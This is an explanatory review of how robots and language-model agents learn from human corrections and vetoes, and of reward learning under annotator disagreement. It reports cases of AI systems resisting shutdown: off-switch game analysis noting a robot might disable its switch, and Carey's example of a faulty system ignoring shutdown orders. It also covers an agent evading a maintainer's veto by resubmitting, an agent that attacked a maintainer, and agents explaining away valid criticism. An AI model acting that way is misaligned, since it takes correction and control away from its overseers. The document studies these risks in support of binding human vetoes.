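This method determines how much the robot should learn from a correction, but not what it should do next. The arm gives way while the person pushes, but when they let go, a robot that has learned almost nothing returns to roughly its old plan, and the cup may tilt again. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with someone could stop and ask when its confidence is low, while an assistive robot could dismiss the correction and carry on.

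If the coding agent can't explain why a human closed its upgrade, it should keep the upgrade closed without changing its beliefs about upgrades. Dismissing the rejection would be a bad default, because an agent that reopened the upgrade would be disobeying the rejection as well as failing to learn from it.

### What happened with real people

To calibrate the method, the researchers asked 12 people to push the arm once as it carried a cup, correcting the cup's angle or its distance from the table or the person. They then varied which features the robot knew about, so that the same push could count as explained or unexplained. Estimates of β were significantly higher for explained pushes (p = 0.0017). Unexplained pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so a standard learner would have learned the wrong thing from them.

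The main study also had 12 participants, ten of them with technical backgrounds and none with experience of this robot. The robot either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and it either did or did not represent the feature that needed correcting, which made four tasks. Each participant did all four with a standard learner and with the new one, in random order and without knowing how either worked. They saw the faulty path and the desired one, practised once, and then corrected the robot in two recorded rounds.

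| Measure | Robot lacked the feature | Robot had the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the robot's path and the desired one | Smaller with the new method (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Total movement of the weights during learning | Less with the new method (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046). They did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because the method stops the robot from drawing a false conclusion about the table but can't teach it that cups should be upright.

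With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest loss of learning in the tasks where the robot had the feature. The experiment also appears in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

### When some hypothesis always fits

The researchers also had 12 people guide the arm through whole movements. When participants kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot did not represent, the robot's confidence was appropriately low. But from a different starting position, some of these routes happened to avoid a laptop, which the robot did represent. For those routes, the robot was confident that people were protecting the laptop. This is ordinary reward misattribution, and the confidence estimate did not detect it.

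Confidence can also be low when the robot has the right feature. People trying to keep the cup near the table lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favoured dropping it to table height at once. A single demonstration therefore looked like noise, although all 12 together led to the right answer. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

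They think their biggest limitation is that a robot may lack the right hypothesis and still explain the input fairly well with a wrong one. The more hypotheses it can express, the more often this will happen. The only remedy they see is a lot of varied input, since a wrong hypothesis that fits one push is unlikely to fit all of them.

This is probably a severe problem for large language models. A language model can suggest a reason for almost any rejection, such as the patch's length, its style, the choice of library or the maintainer's mood. If confidence measures how well the best hypothesis fits, it will nearly always be high, and so it will be almost useless for judging whether the hypothesis is right.

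Most rejections of text and code also lack the information about effort that the robot relied on. A thumbs-down takes one click whatever the reason, so the observed action is also the one that takes the least effort. ‖u‖² and ‖u*‖² are then equal, so the formula divides by zero, which amounts to unlimited confidence in every click. Edits may be more useful. If someone rewrites a whole paragraph when deleting one sentence would have shortened it as much, a wish for brevity doesn't explain the edit well. But this extrapolates from the robot experiments, which did not involve text.

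A better check may be whether a language model's explanation predicts the maintainer's later decisions. If the model explains a closure by saying that the maintainer dislikes large patches, the maintainer should accept small ones more often. The developer can record that prediction before the next few proposals and compare it with what other explanations predict. An explanation that the model makes up afterwards to fit each closure would fail this check, however plausible it sounds.

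### Getting clearer corrections from people

Recent work in robotics tries to collect corrections that have fewer possible explanations. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, note that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, so the correction has several possible explanations. In their system, the robot's motion stays fixed and the person moves the objects around it until the motion is acceptable, so only the object that moved can explain the edit.

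The researchers tested this in a scene where a cup stood next to the laptop and only the laptop mattered. No model learned to ignore the cup from corrections to the robot's path, because each one treated the area around both objects as bad. When the training data showed the laptop moving away, one of their models learned something close to the true preference. Two others treated too wide an area as bad, and an earlier method failed altogether. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so the results show that edits that move the laptop contain the necessary information, but not that ordinary users would supply it.

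*Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, the earlier method that Ngui and colleagues build on, deals with missing features more directly. A person moves the robot from places where the missing feature is strong to places where it is weak, such as from above the laptop to beside it, and a neural network learns the feature from these movements. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot identifies which features its training data covered too thinly and asks for feedback on them. Both methods respond to low confidence by seeking more information, whereas the 2020 method mostly just learned less.

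*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) questions two assumptions behind much of this research, that people correct a robot only when it is about to make a mistake and that they can judge accurately when a correction is needed, so that leaving the robot alone counts as approval. It points out that earlier work had not considered how the robot's own behaviour affects people's willingness to step in. If people correct a clumsy-looking robot sooner, they might correct a motion one day and allow the same motion on another.

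### A veto as evidence about what the person wants

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that uncertainty about people's goals can give a robot a reason to allow the pushes it learns from. In the game, a robot is considering an action that has value U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

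Suppose, with invented numbers, that the action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, a person who always decides correctly will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The robot does better by leaving the off switch alone, because the person will use it only when the robot would otherwise do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person is rational, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

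But people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability q, waiting is worth 8(1 − q) − 4q, or 8 − 12q. This is more than 4 only if q is below one third. If the robot thinks there is only a 2% chance that the action is bad, acting at once is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2q, so the robot should wait only if the person makes the wrong decision less than about 4% of the time.

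The paper gives a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(C)

Δ is the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative. π is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person's decisions depend on how good the action is. The second is what it would expect to lose if they didn't. As σ shrinks, the gain disappears, and a robot that is certain of U defers only to a person who never errs.

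In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't choose useful actions to propose. The game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the veto. If the robot had other sources of information, it might do better to disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

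*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who repeatedly gives a robot orders. The robot either obeys each order or does what it estimates the person would prefer, given all the orders so far. If people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, a robot with a correct model does better on average than one that always obeys. It must sometimes disobey to gain this advantage, and in the long run it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

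The result depends on the robot's model. In their simulations, robots whose models lacked some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features erred on the side of obeying, but still did better than those that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots more features than they seem to need. This is good advice about obedience, but a larger model also makes it harder to notice when the right hypothesis is missing.

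They also propose a test for whether the robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders, fits its model to each one separately, and checks whether the fitted model would have chosen the action the person ordered. A good model fitted with the method they recommend should nearly always choose that action. If the robot's model often doesn't, the robot obeys from then on. In the simulations, this improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and did not harm the others.

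Like the estimate of β, this test checks whether any of the robot's hypotheses can explain what the person did. When none can, Milli and colleagues have the robot obey the person, while Bobu and colleagues have it leave its weights mostly unchanged. These responses are compatible because a robot can comply with a rejection without changing its beliefs.

### Letting a veto bind whatever its cause

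In both papers the robot obeys because it infers that obeying is best, so a fault in its model can remove its reason to obey. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the risky action's actual value. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that causes the system to compute 54 instead of −50.

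The faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. The fault and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the average value of the outcome by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average whatever orders they give. An off switch doesn't help if the system treats the shutdown order only as evidence about the person's preferences, since no such evidence could make shutting down look better.

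If the designers hard-code the system to obey a shutdown order, the person can order the safe action and then shut the system down if it disobeys. This has a value of 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, which averages to 0.9.

Carey also shows that the test from Milli and colleagues can miss a fault. Suppose a system's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same. If the person keeps ordering the good action, the system predicts every order correctly and passes the test, but it performs the bad action every time once the trial period ends.

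Carey wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. But the system may still have reasons to avoid situations in which the module applies. Giving it a large reward for shutting down can make a correctly working system shut itself down. Giving it exactly the reward it would otherwise have received solves the problem only if avoiding the module reduces its reward. Carey thinks a suitable design is feasible but doesn't supply one.

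Coding agents are often already subject to a crude form of binding veto, because the maintainer controls merging. When the maintainer closes a proposal, it stays closed whatever the agent concludes about the maintainer's reasons. But an agent that is allowed to open new proposals can get around the veto by submitting the same upgrade again, so the rule also has to cover resubmission.

One objection is that people give bad orders. Milli and colleagues mention a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual. The usual reply is to settle in advance who may issue a veto, instead of letting the system judge whether each veto is wise. Orseau and Armstrong similarly say that an agent should be interruptible only in the ways its designers specify, not by anyone at any time. In their framework, an interruption can also trigger a safe manoeuvre, such as stepping back from a cliff, when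 stopping would be dangerous.

A binding veto still has a downside whenever an authorised person is wrong. For a library upgrade the downside is usually a delay, which seems acceptable if it means not having to trust the agent's diagnosis. It could be much more serious for a medical device. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) considers when machines should decline to comply, but points out that machines are sometimes wrong too, so operators should not always accept a refusal.

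### Whether the system would dismiss valid criticism

A system that can attribute rejections to human mistakes or constraints can easily explain away its own errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent believes 5% of its patches are faulty. The maintainer rejects 90% of faulty patches, and also 20% of sound ones because of constraints. After a rejection, the agent puts the probability of a fault at 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.19), or about 19%. If 30% of its patches are really faulty, the correct probability is about 66%. The agent would greatly underweight most of the valid criticism it received.

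The agent has some evidence that something is wrong, because it expects the maintainer to reject 23.5% of its patches but the maintainer rejects 41%. It could explain the difference by assuming that constraints block 38% of sound patches rather than 20%. As with the error and constraint rates earlier, it can't tell from the number of rejections whether this is right. The agent that attacked matplotlib's maintainer likewise blamed its reviewer rather than its code.

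When the maintainer's veto is binding, a faulty patch stays out of the project even if the agent wrongly blames the rejection on a constraint. The agent doesn't learn what was wrong with the patch, so it will probably repeat the fault and the maintainer will have to catch it again. But this is much less serious than an agent overriding people it considers mistaken.

The robot experiment provides a little direct evidence. The robot that could discount pushes did not learn significantly less from the pushes it should have learned from. But it judged pushes by their physical effort and had been calibrated on pushes with known purposes. A language model that speculates about a maintainer's workload has no such calibration, so the result is limited evidence about whether the model would still learn from the rejections it should learn from.

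Developers could reduce the risk by requiring outside evidence, such as a freeze on the release calendar, before the system attributes a rejection to a constraint. Without such evidence, the system should treat the cause as unknown and keep the rejection on record without counting it fully as an error.

A developer could also measure the bias directly by planting known faults in some patches, with the reviewers' agreement and no risk of a merge, and counting how often the system blames the reviewer when those patches are rejected. If it often does, it is setting w too low, and the developer can correct this before the system learns from real rejections.

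## Telling missing context from differing values

When two maintainers of a project disagree on whether to approve an upgrade, one of them may lack a fact, or their values may differ. The basic test is to supply the missing facts and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

This test should change only what the judges know. The outputs have to stay the same, or the judges may be reacting to a better output rather than to the new fact. Some judges should also re-evaluate the outputs without receiving the fact, because people sometimes change their minds on a second look anyway.

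### What happened when judges got more context

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tried this with requests to chatbots. If someone asks whether coffee is good for you without saying whether they have high blood pressure, a judge comparing two answers has to guess. The researchers had three language models label 3,580 requests from five benchmark datasets, and all three labeled 1,881 of them as needing more context. The models then wrote up to ten follow-up questions per request, with plausible answers.

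People compared answers from three pairs of chatbots, with 100 requests per pair in each condition and three judges per comparison. The results for one pair were:

| Who saw the context | Preferred GPT-4o | Preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40.2% | 48.8% | 11.0% |
| The judges | 40.9% | 50.5% | 8.6% |
| The judges and the chatbots | 52.8% | 33.0% | 14.3% |

Only the middle row isolates the effect of giving the judges extra context, and their verdicts barely changed. The ranking flipped once the chatbots also had the context and wrote different answers. A second pair showed the same pattern. In the third, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share fell from 59% to 46% when only the judges had the context, mostly because of extra ties. With about 80 decided comparisons in each condition, that drop could be due to chance.

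Agreement among the human judges rose by 3 to 5 points in the clean test, but the increase was not statistically significant. Agreement rose by 8 to 11 points when language models acted as judges, and they reversed their verdict on GPT-4o and Gemini even though the answers had not changed.

The small effect on human judges doesn't show that they held different values. If neither answer about coffee mentions blood pressure, learning that the user has high blood pressure makes both look worse and gives a judge no reason to switch between them. Human agreement was about 80% on pairs where one answer met more of the user's stated needs than the other. Each person judged in only one condition, so we don't know how many would have changed their verdict in the other condition, and changes in opposite directions would cancel out.

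Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built a dataset of over 20,000 examples in which the same two answers appear with two contexts, each favouring a different answer. In one example, a student wants an essay defending pineapple on pizza. The answer about vitamins is better for a nutrition class, and the answer about sales is better for a business competition. An ordinary reward model picked the intended answer 51% of the time without context, 75% with a description of the situation, and 87% with a sentence stating what mattered.

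GPT-4 wrote the examples so that the verdicts would flip, so the dataset can't show how often missing context causes real disagreements. It is better evidence about whether models use the context they receive, and they often don't. One reward model, told to give bad answers the higher ratings, still agreed with people's original choices 72% of the time. If a developer using a model in place of human judges adds a fact and the verdict stays the same, they can't tell whether the fact was irrelevant or the model ignored it.

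### How the test misleads

The context given to judges can include values as well as facts. Some of the follow-up questions in *Contextualized Evaluations* ask how long the answer should be, or which cultural perspective it should take. A judge who reads that the user wants a short summary will mark down a long answer, even if the judge prefers long ones. If agreement rises when judges see this kind of context, that shows they can apply a stranger's preferences, not that they shared values and had disagreed only because they lacked a fact.

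A preference can be missing context or a difference in values, depending on whose verdict is at issue. If a maintainer prefers old libraries, an agent that works only for her may not know that fact, but when she and another maintainer have to agree on an upgrade, her preference is what they disagree about.

Whoever writes the context for a comparison should not know which answer the user chose, because they could write that choice into the context. In the extreme case, the context would just name the preferred answer, which would predict every verdict without explaining any of them. Pitis and colleagues added contexts written by GPT-4 to 1,000 real comparisons from a public chatbot site. When GPT-4 saw only the request and the two answers, an ordinary reward model's agreement with users rose from 77.6% to 79.3%. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the user had chosen, agreement rose to 85.9%.

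People may also disagree about which facts matter. *Disagreement as a way to study misinformation and its effects* (2024) argues that values and ways of weighing evidence affect what information people consider relevant. A maintainer who cares about stability will ask for crash reports, and one who cares about features will read the release notes. A developer who supplies only the release notes has favoured the second maintainer, and may then conclude that facts don't persuade the first.

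Facts can fail to persuade because of what accompanies them. *Disagreement Spillovers* (2024) describes an experiment in which people read an argument for or against joining a Pacific trade agreement, sometimes bundled with a stance on abortion. The argument was much less persuasive to those who rejected the stance. Someone applying the simple test would see that the disagreement about trade persisted and attribute it to differing values, but the relevant values concerned abortion.

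People with the same facts and aims can still expect different results. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed three debates about AI risks and found that the speakers differed more over causes and predictions than over specific facts or which outcomes were desirable. Speakers often leave their values unstated, though the method tried to recover unstated premises. Two maintainers who both want stability may disagree about whether an upgrade will break something next month. The facts they have now won't settle that, but running the upgrade on a spare server for a month might.

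The opposite mistake is to treat agreement as proof that the verdict is now right. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, warn that annotators can agree because they have all misread the instructions in the same way. They separate five sources of trouble (error, ambiguity, too little information, subjectivity and the annotator's identity) and argue that each needs a different remedy. Unclear instructions are among the easier problems to fix, since developers can rewrite them, as *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) points out. But real cases are hard to sort. *ToxiREX* (2026), which presents a dataset of judgements about toxic comments, reviewed its annotators' disagreements and needed a leftover category for those it could not explain.

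### Why annotators disagree

The most detailed count for chatbot answers comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*. They used two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers, MultiPref with 10,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 with 12,000. Leaving out cases where everyone was nearly indifferent, annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. The researchers developed a list of causes by reading disagreements from both. The shares add up to more than 100% because one disagreement can have several causes:

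| Class | Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
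| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes that annotators missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. The table supports the claim about mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that the annotators' values differ. When they disagree because a request has several readings, they are missing context. The right level of complexity depends on what the user already knows. The annotators had to guess this, which may also explain some of their disagreements about length. *Contextualized Evaluations* treats length, format and expertise as context that a follow-up question could supply. Nobody gave these annotators the missing facts and asked them again, so it is unknown how many disagreements came from missing context and how many from differing values.

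Standard reward models don't detect such disagreements. Developers usually train them on only the majority's verdict for each pair. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between a model's scores for two responses signals a divisive pair. They measured how often a model ranked a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, where guessing gives 0.5. The standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, and training on every annotator's verdict didn't help. Language models acting as judges picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref's divisive pairs and 73% of the pairs on which people agreed.

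### How ordinary training pools people

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what a reward model learns from such a mixture. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's verdicts but isn't an input to the reward model. This is broader than missing context because it includes not just facts that only the person can see, but also who the person is, which instructions they followed, and inconsistency.

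They prove that ordinary preference learning ranks outputs by their *Borda count*, the score in a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. An output's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The proof is short. When the Bradley-Terry scores r fit the comparisons as well as possible, every output a satisfies

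average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

The right-hand side is a's Borda count. The left-hand side increases with the score r(a), so an output with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The result assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn outputs and a model that can give each output any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

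Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. It can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States, but 80% of its users have high incomes. Suppose it can show one of three pieces of advice, with these invented values:

| Advice | Value to high-income students (80%) | Value to low-income students (20%) | Average value | Borda count |
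|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 5 | 4 | 4.8 | 90% |
| List of deadlines | 4 | 3 | 3.8 | 40% |
| Pell Grant | 3 | 20 | 6.4 | 20% |

Everyone prefers the essay tips to the deadlines, and 80% prefer the tips to the grant, so the tips win an average of 90% of their comparisons. The grant wins only 20% of its comparisons with either alternative, so it has the lowest score despite having the highest average value. It would still come last if it were worth 2,000 to the low-income students, because a comparison records which option a person prefers but not by how much.

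Borda count can rank an output first even when a majority prefers another one. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count, the average of those win rates, is 60%. Y beats X only 40% of the time but always beats Z, so its count is 70%, the highest of the three. Without Z in the comparisons, X would have won. The reward model's ranking therefore depends on which other outputs the developers included. If they first replace each comparison with the majority's preference, X wins again, because the model then ranks outputs by how many others they beat head-to-head.

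Pooling comparisons doesn't distort the ranking when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every output's value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

The disagreement in the grant example may come from missing context rather than differing preferences. Both groups could well agree that information about grants should go to students who qualify. If the reward model received the student's income as an input, the groups would no longer disagree. But people might still disagree about whether a chatbot should explain how to physically discipline a pet, no matter how much context the model had.

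### Scores with a spread

*Distributional preference learning*, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, predicts a range of scores for each output. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that a person prefers a to b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ turns its input into a probability using the normal distribution. If the means are 2 and 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the probability is 92%. If both are 2, it is 64%. The model can thus represent a better average along with a lot of disagreement.

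The researchers tested this on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers rather than from hidden context. That share was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A model that judged each answer by the bottom of its range of scores did so 13% of the time, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers.

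A wide spread is not enough to identify its cause. In this experiment, the raters were answering different questions, so they may not have disagreed about anything. Suppose half the maintainers score an upgrade 0 and the other half score it 4. The predicted spread is the same whether they want different things, know different facts, followed different instructions or are each deciding by mood.

Asking the same people more than once helps with the last possibility. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views. When a question is repeated, indifferent people give the same answer about half the time and people with strong views nearly always do, provided they aren't just remembering their first answer. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify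 how many people of each type there are. Separating facts from values still requires the context test.

Zhang and colleagues later improved the method by also using ties and the strength of people's preferences. Their versions scored between 0.58 and 0.65 at spotting divisive pairs, better than guessing but far from reliable. These were small models from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

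### Personal and plural reward models

More recent work tries to learn what each person or group wants. A plural approach trains several reward models, often one for each cluster of similar annotators. A personal approach usually gives everyone a different mixture of the same few components:

r_n(y) = w_n1·v_1(y) + … + w_nK·v_K(y)

Here v_1 to v_K are scores that all users share, which might correspond to brevity or caution, and the weights w_n measure how much person n cares about each. A new user needs only a handful of weights, so a few verdicts can narrow them down considerably. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) starts from such a model. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) learns the shared components from comparisons that don't record who made them, then fits a new user from a small number of questions. *Personalized Alignment Revisited*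 (2026) finds that such data are sufficient only if the original users vary enough to reveal the ways later users will differ.

Pitis and colleagues had already shown that, in favourable conditions, a few earlier verdicts can improve a model's predictions of a user's other verdicts. With no information about the user, their model matched 53% of the user's verdicts. This rose to 64% with a profile inferred from two earlier verdicts and to 76% with one inferred from 32, close to the 80% it achieved with the true profile. But GPT-4 had invented both the users and their verdicts, and real people are less consistent. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models against users' histories and stated preferences.

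A personal reward model doesn't require a personal chatbot. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes options that need fewer resources, such as having one shared model write several answers and using the personal reward model to choose among them.

Like ordinary reward models, these methods can mistake a factual constraint for a preference, for example by treating closures caused by one customer's old server as evidence that the maintainer dislikes upgrades. It is safer to run the context test before fitting a weight.

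### What to do once values are known to differ

If people still disagree after the test, developers have to decide what the system should do. They can give different people different outputs, combine those people's preferences into one, or follow a stated policy.

When people need different things, the case for personalising is simple. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, imagine two equally large groups that prefer different answers, each valuing its preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any single policy achieves an average of 0.5, while giving each group its own answer achieves 1. They also tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group got about 93% of the value of that group's best single choice, compared with 78% under a method that ignored groups. The training comparisons were simulated,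 and the method works this well only if group membership helps predict what people like.

Halpern and colleagues relay the main worry, that personalising may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think. The flattering version of GPT-4o shows the risk of giving people what they approve of. Personalising is also harder to defend when an answer affects someone other than the user, as instructions for a weapon would.

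Those who favour aggregation can reply that a single system is easier to inspect, and that pooling may lose less than its critics suggest. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by *distortion*, the best achievable average value divided by the average value a method achieves. They prove that with one comparison per person, every method has a distortion of at least

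(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

for some population, where β is how reliably people choose what they prefer and values run from 0 to 1. At β = 1 this is 1.08, and at β = 5 it is 2.53, which means achieving only 40% of the best average. Ordinary reward-model training can do far worse, with losses that grow exponentially in β when developers also keep the trained model close to its starting point.

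*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the outputs people compared and the outputs the model produced before this training. When the two match, the loss grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. This is encouraging for aggregation, because developers can choose which outputs people compare. Both results concern worst cases, though, and neither shows how much current chatbots lose.

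An answer with high average utility can still be unfair. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends maximising average utility as a consequence of widely accepted axioms. Halpern and colleagues point out that averaging treats an answer worth 2 to everyone as equal to one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, though some reasonable rules would prefer the first. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) therefore examines how pooling affects each participant or group, as well as the total.

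One advantage of a stated policy is that people can read it and object to it. For example, Zhang and colleagues mention refusing a request if any user thinks the model should refuse, and asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous. The refusal rule gives the most cautious person a veto. If each rater independently objects to a harmless request 5% of the time (an invented figure), four raters would block 19% of such requests and twenty would block 64%. A cautious policy may also lower a model's evaluation scores. When annotators disagreed about whether to comply, a language model acting as judge preferred the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

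Writing a policy doesn't remove the disagreement either, because someone has to choose the principles and decide what happens when they conflict. *The Specification Trap* (2025) criticises reward models for combining incompatible values into one fixed target, and extends the criticism to constitutional AI, in which developers train a model using written principles.

The choice depends a lot on whether people can have different outputs. Two coffee drinkers can, but two maintainers of one codebase need a single decision on whether to upgrade the library. A written rule would at least let the maintainer who loses the argument see why. The agent could still give one maintainer a long explanation and the other a short one, which seems harmless. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* combines the approaches in a similar way, by learning personal reward models and then using them as a jury after a democratic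 filtering stage.

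## What natural-language feedback adds

Suppose the maintainer closes the library upgrade and writes, "This breaks for the customer on the old server, which can't load version 3. Leave them on version 2." *Natural-language feedback* like this, comments in ordinary words about what was wrong or should change, can supply nearly everything that is missing when someone closes a change without comment. The maintainer names the fault, the fix and the fact that the agent lacked, and limits the lesson to one customer. Comments can also show that the person is missing a fact, as when a maintainer who hasn't heard about the security hole writes that there is "no reason to upgrade".

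Most comments contain only some of this. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much the different parts help. They had a language model plant errors in good answers to 500 hard questions by reversing cause and effect, deleting an essential detail, swapping a name or number, or inverting a piece of logic. The same model wrote three comments on each error: one gave the fix, one pointed out the problem, and one said only that the answer was wrong. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then tried to improve the answers, and another model checked whether the error was gone.

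| Comment | Errors fixed by the large model | Errors fixed by the small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The two middle rows come from a smaller sample. A bare "wrong" helped overall, probably because it prompted the model to look for an error, but most of the benefit came from the content of the comments. With reversed causes, the large model did worse after "wrong" than after no comment (79.6% against 84.8%). These comments were unusually good because the person who wrote them had planted the error. Real users are often vaguer and sometimes mistaken.

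### Finding feedback in ordinary conversations

Few people rate answers. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users leave feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Many more react in their next message. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 conversations from a public collection of chats with 25 language models, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them. They sorted these into five types:

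| What the user does | Typical wording | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and how to correct it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Points out an error without a correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Approves | "Thank you!" | 9 |

These types describe how users react, not why. Users may rephrase a request because the model misread it or because they left something out the first time. A correction is easier to diagnose because a developer can check whether the user had already supplied the information. For example, "I said Tuesday" points to model error if the user did ask for Tuesday in the request, while "It has to be Tuesday, I'm away on Monday" points to missing context if the user hadn't specified a day.

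The researchers then had a language model look for feedback. In the hand-labelled conversations, it marked 134 passages, of which 58 (43%) were real feedback, and it found 58% of all the real feedback. Across the whole collection it marked 173,859 passages, of which perhaps 75,000 are real if the same precision holds. Many of the false alarms were debatable, and a second person who relabelled some of the conversations agreed only fairly well with the original labels about which messages contained feedback (a kappa of 0.65).

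Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the opening request in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of them. That rate is probably too high for chats in general, because about two thirds of the conversations came from the set in which the 2024 study had already found feedback. When GPT-4o-mini labelled every message, it found only 36% of those with feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained any. Newer models would presumably do better, but some dissatisfaction may not show in the messages at all.

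*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of user dissatisfaction on 824 messages from people who had marked which of ChatGPT's answers dissatisfied them. About 18% of the messages followed such an answer. Each detector's score measured how well it ranked these messages ahead of the others, with random guessing scoring 17.8% and a perfect ranking 100%. The best detector scored about 33%. One small model scored 33.1% when given the user's message and 32.0% when given only the chatbot's answer, so the message added almost nothing. Some detectors also misclassified ordinary changes of topic as dissatisfaction.

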